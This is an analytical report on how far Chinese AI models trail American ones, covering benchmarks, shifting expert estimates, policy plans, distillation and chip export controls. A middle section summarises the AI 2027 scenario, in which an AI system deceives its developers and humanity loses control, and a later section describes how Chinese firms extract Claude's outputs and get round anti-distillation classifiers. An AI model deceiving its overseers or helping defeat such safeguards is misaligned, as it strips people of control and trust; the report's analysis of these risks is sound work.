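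Chinese developers may do well on the first two because they concentrate on the same skills. The newsletter Interconnects judged that GLM-5.3 was probably narrower than Claude Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhipu AI had built GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 much more reinforcement learning, and it could not process images. The newsletter said that a company whose models are at an earlier stage of adoption can aim for the most valuable uses, while OpenAI and Anthropic must serve many customers with very different needs. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use.

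Both kinds of index are valid. For a software company choosing a model, K3 may have been only weeks behind. A government planning a pause would care more about research ability and weapons-related skills, for which Moonshot published hardly any results, and should give the longer lags more weight than the coding rankings.

### Tests near their ceiling

Scores bunched near a test's maximum hide differences in ability. Stanford HAI found that the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60 per cent to close to 100 per cent of human performance in one year. On some professional tests in fields such as tax and law, only three percentage points separated the top 15 models. A Chinese model three points behind the leader on such a test could rank anywhere from second to fifteenth.

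K3 looked much weaker on the hardest tests of 2026, where it trailed a seven-month-old model on FrontierMath and completed no full exploits on ExploitBench. But hard tests can exaggerate a gap. If only the newest American models can pass a test's final stage, a follower scores zero until it learns the necessary skill, and the score doesn't show its steady progress before then.

The best models still lost about 17 points out of 100 on LiveBench in October, so saturation alone does not explain Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 per cent. The average could hide differences, though, if most of the lost points came from a few tasks that no model could do.

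### Contaminated tests and training for the test

A test is contaminated when developers have trained a model on its questions, on purpose or by accident. Critics suspected something similar of K3. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, an opinion column published a week after K3's launch, compared benchmarks to take-home tests that are fairly easy to cheat on. The columnist thought that K3 was "meh" in real use and that Chinese open-weight models tend to attract a lot of attention and then disappoint.

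Interconnects considered GLM-5.3's published scores genuine and disagreed with the claim of cheating, but it partly agreed about the incentive. It said Zhipu AI probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, since a high ranking helps its share price and fundraising. But many developers, including American ones, buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 had mixed reputations among users despite excellent scores, so a disappointing model doesn't prove that its developer cheated.

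American developers have faced similar accusations. In 2025, critics said that Meta had used special versions of Llama 4 to climb leaderboards and might have trained it on test questions, which Meta disputed. Training on test questions narrows the measured gap only if Chinese developers do it more. The best evidence that they do still comes from only one model, V4 Pro, which CAISI found did much worse on tests its developer could not have seen.

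Faulty benchmark questions also add errors. Stanford HAI reported a review of nine widely used benchmarks in which 2 to 42 per cent of questions were invalid, depending on the benchmark. Such errors would not favour either country in particular, but they make a 3 per cent difference between two models hard to take seriously.

### Indexes that changed

Artificial Analysis changed its method shortly before the scores of 65 and 47 appeared. It added tests, including one that tracks how often a model makes things up, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the new tests. The 18-point gap in November is a fair comparison because both models were scored on the same version of the index. But the difference between that gap and the one reported in July is not purely a Chinese decline, because some of it comes from the new tests.

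Changes like this can also ruin forecasts. In July, scaling01 fitted trend lines to Artificial Analysis scores and projected that, if the trends held, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 and Moonshot would pass Anthropic in February 2027. By November the leading Chinese model was far behind on that index, partly because of the new method and partly because of new American models. scaling01 had warned against relying on this index, and the same exercise with ECI scores showed no crossing.

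Bloomberg Intelligence's series has a similar but smaller problem. In July its analysts said the gap had averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, but in October they gave the earlier figure as 15 per cent. Starting from the top of the range makes the fall to 3 per cent look steeper.

### Models held back before release

Measured lags start from release dates, so they are too short if American developers hold back finished models for longer than Chinese ones do:

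actual lag = measured lag + American delay − Chinese delay

According to the newsletter Interconnects, faster releases are probably the largest reason Chinese developers stay near the frontier. It estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic take months to release a finished model, while Zhipu AI probably takes days and spends the extra time improving its scores. The newsletter called it "very, very likely" that the two American companies had far better models in-house than Zhipu AI or Moonshot.

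An adjustment of about two months is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is thin. scaling01 suggested that more thorough American safety testing could add one month. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its limited launch in April. Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model derived from Mythos Preview, reached the public on 9 June, three and a half months after staff got their version. Two months falls between those two delays. scaling01 also presumed in mid-July that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 had finished training. If they had, the delay was at least six or seven weeks, because both companies began releasing them in the first days of September.

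Most of this evidence comes from one company and one family of models. Anthropic's staff may have been using an earlier version than the one the company launched. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how long they hold models before releasing them. That delay may be growing, because Zhipu AI gave selected security partners GLM-5.3 before wider access and planned to publish its parameters about two weeks after the announcement.

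The dates also come from the wrong models. Kimi K3's backward-looking lag on the ECI depends on when OpenAI finished GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, the models closest to it in ability. Mythos Preview was too far ahead of K3 to affect that lag, so its six-week delay is only weak evidence of how long OpenAI held the other two before release. The forward-looking lag, however, depends most on the newest unreleased models, because a pause would start from them.

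Adding two months to allow for unreleased models raises K3's lag on ECI from 4.4–5.3 months to 6.4–7.3 months, and its lag on Artificial Analysis to a little over three months. Even this generous allowance changes K3's lag by less than the choice between the two indexes does.

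## How analysts and plan writers changed their estimates, 2025 to 2026

Between late 2024 and early 2026, several well-known people in AI went from saying China was years behind the United States to saying it was months behind. But on Epoch AI's index, the gap widened during 2025, from about four months when DeepSeek released R1 to seven and a half when it released V3.2 in December. Much of the catching up these people described was a correction to their own earlier estimates, which had been too high.

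The table compares the main estimates. David Sacks, a technology investor, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and now co-chairs his council of science advisers. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind. The table also includes estimates from Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) and from congressional testimony by Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution. A dash means there is no known estimate from before DeepSeek's breakthrough.

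| Who | Earlier estimate | Later estimates | Reason given for the later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt | Two to three years (May 2024) | "Very close" (December 2024), under six months (May 2026), about six months (October 2026) | Strong Chinese models built with weaker chips |
| Zhang Yaqin | Two to three years | About two to three months (late 2026) | None |
| Demis Hassabis | Further behind, no figure | "A matter of months" (January 2026) | Models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu AI |
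| David Sacks | – | Three to six months (early 2025 and June 2025), six to nine months (June 2026) | R1's similarity to o1, none for the longer figure |
| Recorded Future | – | Three to six months (May 2025) | Public ratings of models |
| Chan | – | "Several months or more" (April 2026) | Benchmarks |
| DeepSeek | – | Three to six months (April 2026) | Its own tests against American models |

Toner, Xiao and Ding, who wrote in 2023 that China trailed by years, do not appear to have published a new figure in months.

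### Eric Schmidt changed his mind before R1

In autumn 2023, Schmidt thought China was "a couple years behind" and having trouble keeping up without the best chips, but he still predicted that it would win (Harvard Gazette, 2023). In May 2024, he put the American lead at two or three years and said China was ready to win if it could get the hardware (Barinka, Hyde and Alba, 2024, *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*).

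By November 2024 Eric Schmidt was telling a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind. The Harvard Crimson reported that he blamed Chinese subsidies and China's larger electricity supply, and said that limits on chips had "worked for a while". In a Bloomberg interview about his new book, probably from around the same time, he said he had believed China was two to two and a half years behind until Chinese developers released models that rivalled the best American ones. In a machine transcript in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he names Alibaba's Qwen as one of them.

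In PBS's *Are We Ready for the AI Revolution?* on 13 December 2024, Eric Schmidt said that a trip to China with Henry Kissinger a year and a half earlier had convinced him the country was about two years behind, and that he had been wrong. He said Chinese developers had come "very close to our top models" despite the chip restrictions. Quartz reported that he also said on ABC News that China had caught up within the previous six months.

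Schmidt is the clearest case of someone who revised early, because he said all this before DeepSeek released V3 and more than a month before R1. He was also roughly right, since V3 came out less than two weeks after the PBS interview and matched American models that were six or seven months old.

In May 2026, in remarks transcribed in Meaning in History's *AI Could Be Dangerous, So It's Best To Give Total Control*, he recalled saying a year earlier that China was one to two years behind, and said that "the most recent analysis" put it within six months. His estimate thus seems to have gone from two years to "very close", back to one or two years, and then to six months. Epoch AI's index does not show this narrowing, since its gap stayed between about four and eight and a half months throughout 2025. At about the time he spoke, CAISI published its estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months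 behind.

He may have been thinking of more than models in 2025. That December, *Can China fund its AI ambitions?* (Jiang, 2025) reported that he doubted China could raise enough money for AI, and someone worried about funding might well call a country a year or more behind even if its best model was not. He has also said twice that the chip controls had worked but were losing their effect, in November 2024 and in May 2026, when he said the policy was "largely beginning to not work".

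By October 2026, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt cared less about the size of the gap than about who was using the models. He told a San Francisco conference that China was about six months behind but that most countries would end up using its models, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). He added that the contest was not zero-sum and that China was not America's enemy. On a podcast hosted by Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, he said that if China was only six months behind, the United States was already losing, because Chinese companies were giving their products away. Dünya's *Google'ın eski CEO'sundan yapay zeka uyarısı*, a Turkish report of the interview, says he attributed some of China's progress to smuggled or stolen chips and to distillation.

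At Harvard in 2024, Schmidt instead feared that the first country to build AGI would turn a few months' lead into a lasting advantage. He also has money at stake in the price competition he now describes. UDN's *Google前執行長：儘管技術落後美國六個月 但大陸正贏得AI大戰* cites a Bloomberg estimate that he owns about 1 per cent of Anthropic, which cheap Chinese models could undercut.

His advice on regulation changed much less than his estimates did. When he thought the lead was two or three years, he warned against regulating too early. After he came to think the lead was vanishing, PBS asked him whether China's progress was an argument against restrictions, and he said it was important to let innovation happen "as quickly as we can".

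### Researchers and developers who said "months"

In January 2026 Hassabis told CNBC that Chinese models were closer to Western ones than people had expected one or two years earlier, and "maybe they're only a matter of months behind" (Gülen, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*). TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported the same interview as a prediction that China would close the gap within months. That is a much stronger claim, because a follower can stay a few months behind indefinitely. Hassabis doubted that Chinese companies would make scientific breakthroughs of their own, and he attributed this more to mindset than to talent or hardware. If he is right, they could stay close behind the leaders without overtaking them.

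The technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team gave Chinese companies less than a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the American giants in the next three to five years, mainly because the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing infrastructure (unwire.hk, 2026). His forecast was about overtaking rather than the current lag, so it does not conflict with DeepSeek's figure of three to six months. Both Chinese developers admitted to being behind, which is some evidence that they were, because companies selling models usually have a reason to claim the opposite. However, a Chinese developer might also say this to win sympathy or to get more chips from its government.

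Recorded Future based its estimate of three to six months partly on Elo ratings, the kind Arena uses, and partly on the views of people in the industry. It also said in May 2025 that the lag was shortening. By Epoch AI's index, that was wrong, or at least badly timed. When the report came out on 8 May, R1 was still the best Chinese model, and the American model it matched was nearly eight months old. DeepSeek updated R1 three weeks later and the gap shrank again, but it grew for most of the second half of the year.

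Recorded Future's report, like Toner, Xiao and Ding, cites the Cold War "missile gap". American leaders overspent because they had poor information about Soviet missiles until satellites photographed them, and poor information could also affect the report's own estimate. Recorded Future warned that exaggerated or sudden impressions of Chinese AI could similarly push up spending and change opinions about regulation. Benchmarks provide roughly similar evidence about AI, but they are less reliable than satellite photographs because developers can prepare for them.

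Chan gave a less precise estimate than most. In testimony on 16 April 2026, he told the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that China's best models trailed by "several months or more", which is consistent with almost any of the measurements made that spring. He said American models kept a clear lead on mathematics, coding and long tasks. He also thought distillation could not fully explain how good Chinese models were, because their developers had published real innovations that American researchers recognised.

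For anyone planning around a lead, the more important part of Chan's testimony was that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. He said they wanted to put AI to work in factories, hospitals and government, make models cheaper to run, and stop depending on foreign chips. If everything came down to compute and a race to AGI, he said, the United States would have "the decisive advantage". Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about reaching AGI, and a government can change its priorities quickly. But if Chan is right about Beijing's present aims, American developers might have more time than a measured lag suggests, because their nearest rivals would lack the state support needed to close the gap at full speed.

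### David Sacks's estimate grew and his advice did not change

Shortly after R1 came out, Sacks gave his first estimate in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, saying that the United States was three to six months ahead. He called R1 basically comparable to o1, which he dated to about four months earlier, so he must have been counting from o1-preview. Alper (2025), *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*, reported that he repeated the range in June 2025 and warned that too much regulation could damage American innovation. According to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*, the White House then clarified that he meant only models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind.

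A year later his estimate had gone up. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said in June 2026 that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and so "every month counts". He was arguing against an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He gave no reason for the longer figure, but the revision was sensible, since in May CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind.

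The midpoint of Sacks' range had risen from four and a half months to seven and a half, and he drew the same lesson from it. He did so again in July, after Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard. "This is concerning," he wrote, adding that bans on new data centres and proposals for federal approval of models were "how you lose the AI race". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) noted that he had advocated the same approach for years. His immediate target was probably Anthropic, which had proposed five weeks earlier that the government should be able to block frontier models that failed independent safety tests.

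Sacks's positions can be read as consistent. He thinks the case for drastic regulation is weak, and told Fox Business there was "very little evidence" for an imminent catastrophe. If the danger is small, any delay is a loss, whether the lead is three months or nine. He did accept that Anthropic's Mythos was "at the level of a cyber weapon", and he favoured addressing risks "in a targeted way". On this reading, he disagrees with people who want to slow down mainly about how dangerous the models are, and a new measurement of China's lag would not settle that.

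His argument also assumes that a month of regulatory delay shortens the lead by a month. That is true of a rule that stops training. But an approval process for new models delays their release, and the developer can keep training the next one while it waits. The developer would lose revenue and customer feedback, which could slow it down later, but its most capable internal system need not fall behind by the length of the review. Chinese developers might even find it harder to keep up, since they could not distil an unreleased model.

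Other members of the administration described the same gap as large. A June 2026 episode of Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* played a clip of the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that China was "trailing substantially". Sacks's "only six to nine months" and Bessent's "substantially" could both describe the eight-month figure. Bessent wanted to keep the lead and cited it as evidence of American strength, while Sacks needed it to sound fragile.

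80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and publishes research on AI risk, has used nearly the same number to argue for slowing down. It put the gap at about six months in late 2026 and thought that China could not have stayed so close without American help. It also pointed out that Sacks said every month counted but had pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. Someone who wanted the longest possible lead would probably have pushed to tighten them, although Sacks's allies argue that selling American chips keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology.

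### Three plans from 2025 that set no needed lead

Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, helped to write the administration's own strategy, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*. Fortune (2025) counted more than 90 recommendations, including looser regulation, more data centres and electricity, and exports to approved countries while limiting China's access. The plan sets no lead in months. Sacks had put the lead at three to six months only six weeks earlier, so ignorance of how close the race was hardly explains the omission. Without a target, nobody can judge whether a gap of eight months means that the plan is working. The plan also gives no guidance on how much of a lead a developer could use for safety.

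The other two plans came from people who worry more about losing control of AI. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind. That was close to the real gap in July 2026, when trend lines on the preliminary ECI score put Kimi K3 6.1 months behind.

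In the fictional AI 2027 scenario, the gap shrinks early in 2027 when Chinese spies steal the trained parameters of Agent-2, a model that does much of OpenBrain's research. DeepCent can then use the model to speed up its own work. By autumn OpenBrain has a far better system, but its researchers find signs that the system is deceiving them. With DeepCent only a couple of months behind, OpenBrain has to choose between continuing with a model it distrusts and risking its lead.

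*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, and eventually humanity loses control and dies. In the other, OpenBrain locks down the suspect model and goes back to older systems whose reasoning people can follow. A two-month lead would cover little of the resulting delay, so the American government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its domestic competitors, and OpenBrain uses the extra chips to make up the lost time.

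The story is therefore a partial counterexample to the view that a short lead rules out any slowdown. A country with several times its rival's compute can lose some time and still stay ahead if it concentrates that compute in one project, but it would have to do so quickly, and competing companies there would have to hand over their chips. The story also shows how misleading a lag in months can be once AI does most of the research. If research is going ten times as fast as usual, a follower two months behind lacks twenty months of ordinary progress and can be far less capable.

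In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, and Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which does not rely on a long lead. They proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI would face "preventive sabotage by rivals" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). This could start with cyberattacks on a training run and, at the extreme, extend to physical attacks on data centres.

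Aschenbrenner wanted a lead so long that China would give up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought China would not stand by while the United States pulled ahead, so an American crash programme would invite attack. They thought a bigger lead can make the leader less safe because it frightens the rival more. Their plan requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and damage it in time, which could work whether the gap is two months or two years. They also wanted to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and make the United States more competitive, so they had not given up on staying ahead.

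If the threat holds, both countries have a reason to go slowly, and the time available for safety depends more on mutual fear than on the size of the lead. The threat's weak point is detection, because a data centre is easy to see from above but the training run inside it is not. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips in less than two months, and a decisive improvement in method might come from a smaller experiment. American companies also keep their best models private for weeks or months, so a rival might not learn of a breakthrough until its developer had used it. The country that is behind also needs good hackers to sabotage the leader without bombing it. Kimi K3's poor results at taking over programs in July 2026 suggest that Chinese AI would not yet be much help, though China has skilled human hackers.

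Schmidt's part in the paper is surprising because less than three months earlier he had said on PBS that he wanted to "make sure we win" and had ruled out joint development with China. The paper proposes deterrence rather than cooperation, so it does not entirely contradict his earlier position. But Schmidt had just decided that the American two-year lead never existed, which gave him good reason to look for a strategy that did not require one.

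### How reviewers graded Aschenbrenner on China

Aschenbrenner does not appear to have published a new estimate of the gap since 2024. He has spent much of the time running an investment fund based on his forecasts about chips and electricity. Others have assessed his 2024 essay, and they disagree more about its claims on China than about most of the rest.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of the evidence up to May 2026, rates Aschenbrenner's predictions highly on technology and infrastructure but poorly on politics. He had expected the government to take over the laboratories and tighten export controls, and neither had happened. On China, the review finds that he was right to warn about secrets spreading but had "identified the wrong channel". Chinese developers had caught up on much smaller budgets by reading papers and reverse engineering American products, and had not needed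 to steal trained models.

The review simplifies what Aschenbrenner predicted. He expected China to steal methods first, within 12 to 24 months, and treated the theft of a trained model as a later and worse danger. His forecast that open-weight models would lag by a couple of years was more clearly wrong.

In 2026, readers disagreed online about how well the essay had held up. One argued that no arms race had begun, because China had no frontier developers, only companies that distilled other people's models, and had not launched a state operation to steal model parameters. Another replied that Chinese companies looked far more competitive than in 2024, even allowing for distillation, and that this counted somewhat in Aschenbrenner's favour. But the same reader saw little sign of a national push, because Chinese spending was small and the government had discouraged companies from buying Nvidia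 chips in order to help Huawei. Aschenbrenner could answer that he never claimed China was already racing and that his deadline for the race was 2027 or 2028.

The sharpest disagreement was over whether the absence of known theft proves anything. One commenter doubted that outsiders should expect to have evidence by now. That seems right for methods, because a company using a stolen training technique would look much like one that had developed it independently. Stolen parameters would be easier to notice if a developer released a model based on them, because a Chinese model would suddenly match the best American models. No Chinese release in 2025 was less than about four months behind the American frontier on Epoch AI's index. But a state that stole a frontier model for its own use would have good reason to keep it off the benchmarks.

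If Chinese developers mostly learn from published work and from watching what American products can do, tighter security at American laboratories would lengthen the lead by less than Aschenbrenner hoped. It would still protect trained models, including any automated AI researcher, whose theft he thought could wipe out the whole lead at once.

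## How much of China's closeness depends on American chips and models

Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind on average while training many of their models on American chips and learning from the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. If the United States cut off either, the gap would probably grow. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that without distillation Chinese models would be about 13 months behind. Anthropic made the boldest claim in its policy paper *2028* (2026), arguing that stopping distillation and closing the loopholes in export controls might "lock in a 12-24 month lead".

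### From 16 times the compute to 13 months

According to ChinaTalk, IFP started with the compute advantage of the leading American developers, who have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP concluded that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measured.

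A compute ratio can be turned into a length of time if one knows how fast the leader's effective compute is growing, counting both extra chips and better methods. Suppose it grows *g*-fold a year, and a rival has 1/*R* as much compute but grows at the same rate. Then:

lead in months = 12 × log *R* / log *g*

With *R* = 16, a lead of 13 months implies *g* is about 13, so each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months. 80,000 Hours reports that the gain from distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That is two doublings, or 6.5 months, so IFP's published numbers are consistent with this rule.

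Both inputs are uncertain. Amodei's figures from early 2025, with costs falling fourfold and spending rising tenfold each year, would make *g* about 40. At that rate, 16 times the compute would equal only nine months of progress.

Estimates of the compute ratio vary even more. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the United States had about ten times China's compute capacity. Just Security cited an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the American share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent, a ratio of just over five. Anthropic's paper cited a study that projected a ratio of 11 if the United States tightened its controls. 80,000 Hours put American production of AI computing power at about 50 times China's. The table applies the 3.25-month rule to each ratio.

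| Source of the ratio | American compute as a multiple of China's | Lead in months without distillation | Lead in months if distillation is worth four times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, cited by Just Security | 5.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| RAND | 10 | 10.8 | 4.3 |
| Study cited by Anthropic, with tighter controls | 11 | 11.2 | 4.7 |
| IFP | 16 | 13.0 | 6.5 |
| 80,000 Hours, new production only | 50 | 18.3 | 11.8 |

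If the Federal Reserve's ratio is right, compute alone would explain the whole measured gap, and distillation could hardly be worth six months. IFP's ratio suits the question better because it compares the companies that build the models rather than whole countries. But those companies also use their chips to serve customers, and the American companies have far more customers. ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users. The ratio of chips available for research may therefore be lower than 16.

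### What the experiments on distillation found

IFP based its distillation figure partly on experiments with DeepSeek-R1, evidence that ChinaTalk considered useful but scarce. DeepSeek had trained smaller models, including some from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, on R1's answers. Epoch AI's Anson Ho found that distillation gave the same result with several times less pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond, and at least a hundred times less on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

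Ho distrusted such a large difference between two tests. He also found that distillation works less well for smaller student models. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, while its 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 per cent and its 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9 per cent.

Broader comparisons gave smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only part of its training, so Ho treated a sixfold saving as an upper limit. He guessed that distillation could shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold but not remove it. On the 3.25-month rule, a twofold saving would be equal to about three months and a sixfold saving to about eight. IFP's figure of 6.5 months is reasonable within that range, but the evidence does not narrow the range much further.

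To measure the effect of distillation directly, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). This would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require training data that only the Chinese companies have. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models do better on software engineering than on abstract puzzles, which could mean that software skills are easier to distil or that Chinese companies care more about them.

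Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington also thought the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The article put the current gap at three to six months, so by his estimate it would still be less than a year.

### Other ways to keep up with less compute

Ho considered two other explanations for how companies with a tenth of the compute stay close. One is that a shortage of chips forces them to invent better methods, as Brookings argued about DeepSeek. DeepSeek has invented several. But a company with more chips can run more experiments and pay higher salaries, and OpenAI and Google developed reasoning models and most of the other big advances. Ho thought richer companies probably innovate faster.

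The other explanation is that Chinese companies copy American methods. An academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. However, leaders can copy followers too, especially when the followers publish their models. A company that learns a new method must then train a new model with it, which might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not spared them most of the computing that research requires.

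That left distillation as Ho's most convincing explanation. ChinaTalk thought that all forms of drafting together were worth somewhat more than IFP's 6.5 months, partly because a follower can buy older training data and reinforcement learning tasks at a fraction of the original price.

### The campaigns Anthropic reported

Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a growing scale. In February 2026, it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* reported that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts. In September, Anthropic said that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and that Alibaba accounted for 151 million exchanges in three months. Some of the growth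 may reflect better detection, and the totals may overlap.

The volumes were large enough to matter for training. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges in the February report contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI calculates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. MiniMax took around 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about agentic coding, which left DeepSeek and Moonshot with perhaps 30 billion to 75 billion tokens between them. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

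Only Anthropic and the cloud companies that host Claude can see this traffic, so outsiders cannot check the counts. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these claims, since it competes with cheap Chinese models and wants Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation and tighten export controls. Toner (2026), in Senate testimony, cited reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have similar interests. According to an article from Fudan University in Shanghai, the three companies had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they co-founded to advance safety research.

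Some of the evidence comes from China, though. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly said copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it "difficult to truly surpass". He might also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, but there would be little reason for a ban if nobody was distilling. Some leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

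### Does reinforcement learning make distillation less important?

Some AI researchers think the effect of distillation is exaggerated. In their view, distilled answers mainly give a model a start on problems it could not otherwise solve. They think the larger gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, where another model's answers are much less useful. Their best evidence is R1-Zero, which learned to reason without examples. They also point out that American companies pay human experts to write out solutions, and that Chinese companies could do the same, though copying Claude is cheaper.

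*AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), acknowledges that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning. CNAS disagrees in part. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large codebase has been converted to another programming language without losing features. Chinese companies can use American models to grade such work. R1-Zero's gains in mathematics came on problems that are easy to check automatically.

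The two sides agree that distillation saves money. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. A follower that copies the results needs less of that compute. If it could no longer copy, it would have to buy data, use more of its scarce chips, or accept slower progress. IFP's 13 months therefore best describes the gap before Chinese companies find substitutes, which would recover some of the loss in time.

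Losing access to distillation would not hurt all Chinese labs equally. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argued that independent developers need it much more than the big technology companies, which have data from their own products. It noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the big companies distilling its models, but Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of doing so. Still, if the best Chinese model came from a company that did not rely on distillation, cutting off access would lengthen China's lag behind the United States by less than the average effect on Chinese labs suggests.

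### Defences against distillation

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences. They hide their models' full reasoning and run classifiers that flag attempts to extract it. They also check reasoning that customers send back through the API, after a flaw found in August had given Chinese companies access to the hidden text. Anthropic charges for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses them. It said these measures might cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, which suggests that it takes the problem seriously and is not only lobbying.

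Anthropic says early evidence shows a fall of 90 to 99 per cent in the data distillers collect. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to below 1 per cent. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the defences. Even a lasting 90 per cent cut might not be enough, because it would leave 18 million of 180 million messages, more than the total Anthropic complained about in February. A 99 per cent cut would leave fewer than 2 million.

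The defences also leave a lot visible. When a developer uses Claude to write software, Claude edits files and runs tests on the developer's own machine, so its actions cannot be hidden from the developer. A Chinese company can record those actions and the finished code, run the tests to see which attempts worked, and train a model on the successes. It can then continue training with its own reinforcement learning. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary, and student models trained on those reconstructions improved greatly.

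Distillers also don't need their own accounts, because a grey market of Chinese "transfer stations" resells access to Claude through foreign proxies. Some of these stations sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. The defences therefore probably protect mathematical reasoning, where most of the value is in the hidden steps, better than they protect coding. A safety plan should protect coding more, because coding skills help companies automate AI research and help attackers break into computers.

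### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some legally, including more than a million graphics cards in 2026 that fell just under the export limits. They smuggle others, and in one case smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. But they get most of their foreign computing power by renting chips in other countries, mainly Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet to the 300 servers they had rented could have taken months.

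For years this was legal because American rules covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote use by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May. Later in the year the Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres that rent to Chinese companies. By late November, Tom's Hardware was citing a Bloomberg report of spare capacity in the region and a Reuters report that Zhipu AI had postponed releases because it had fewer advanced chips.

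The spare capacity is better evidence that the rules worked than the delays at Zhipu AI, since it suggests that Chinese customers left and others did not immediately replace them. The delays concern one company, which was facing the new defences against distillation at the same time. Zhipu might also have kept training its model while it waited, so a late release need not mean an equally late model.

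By the 3.25-month rule, a Chinese developer that lost half its compute would eventually fall about three more months behind, though not at once, because it would keep the models and methods it already had. DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei's Ascend chips, which would make it less vulnerable to rental rules. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 910B was a third as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and a third of the price, so computation cost about the same. Quantity is a bigger problem for Huawei. Anthropic cited a forecast that Huawei's output of computing power would be 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

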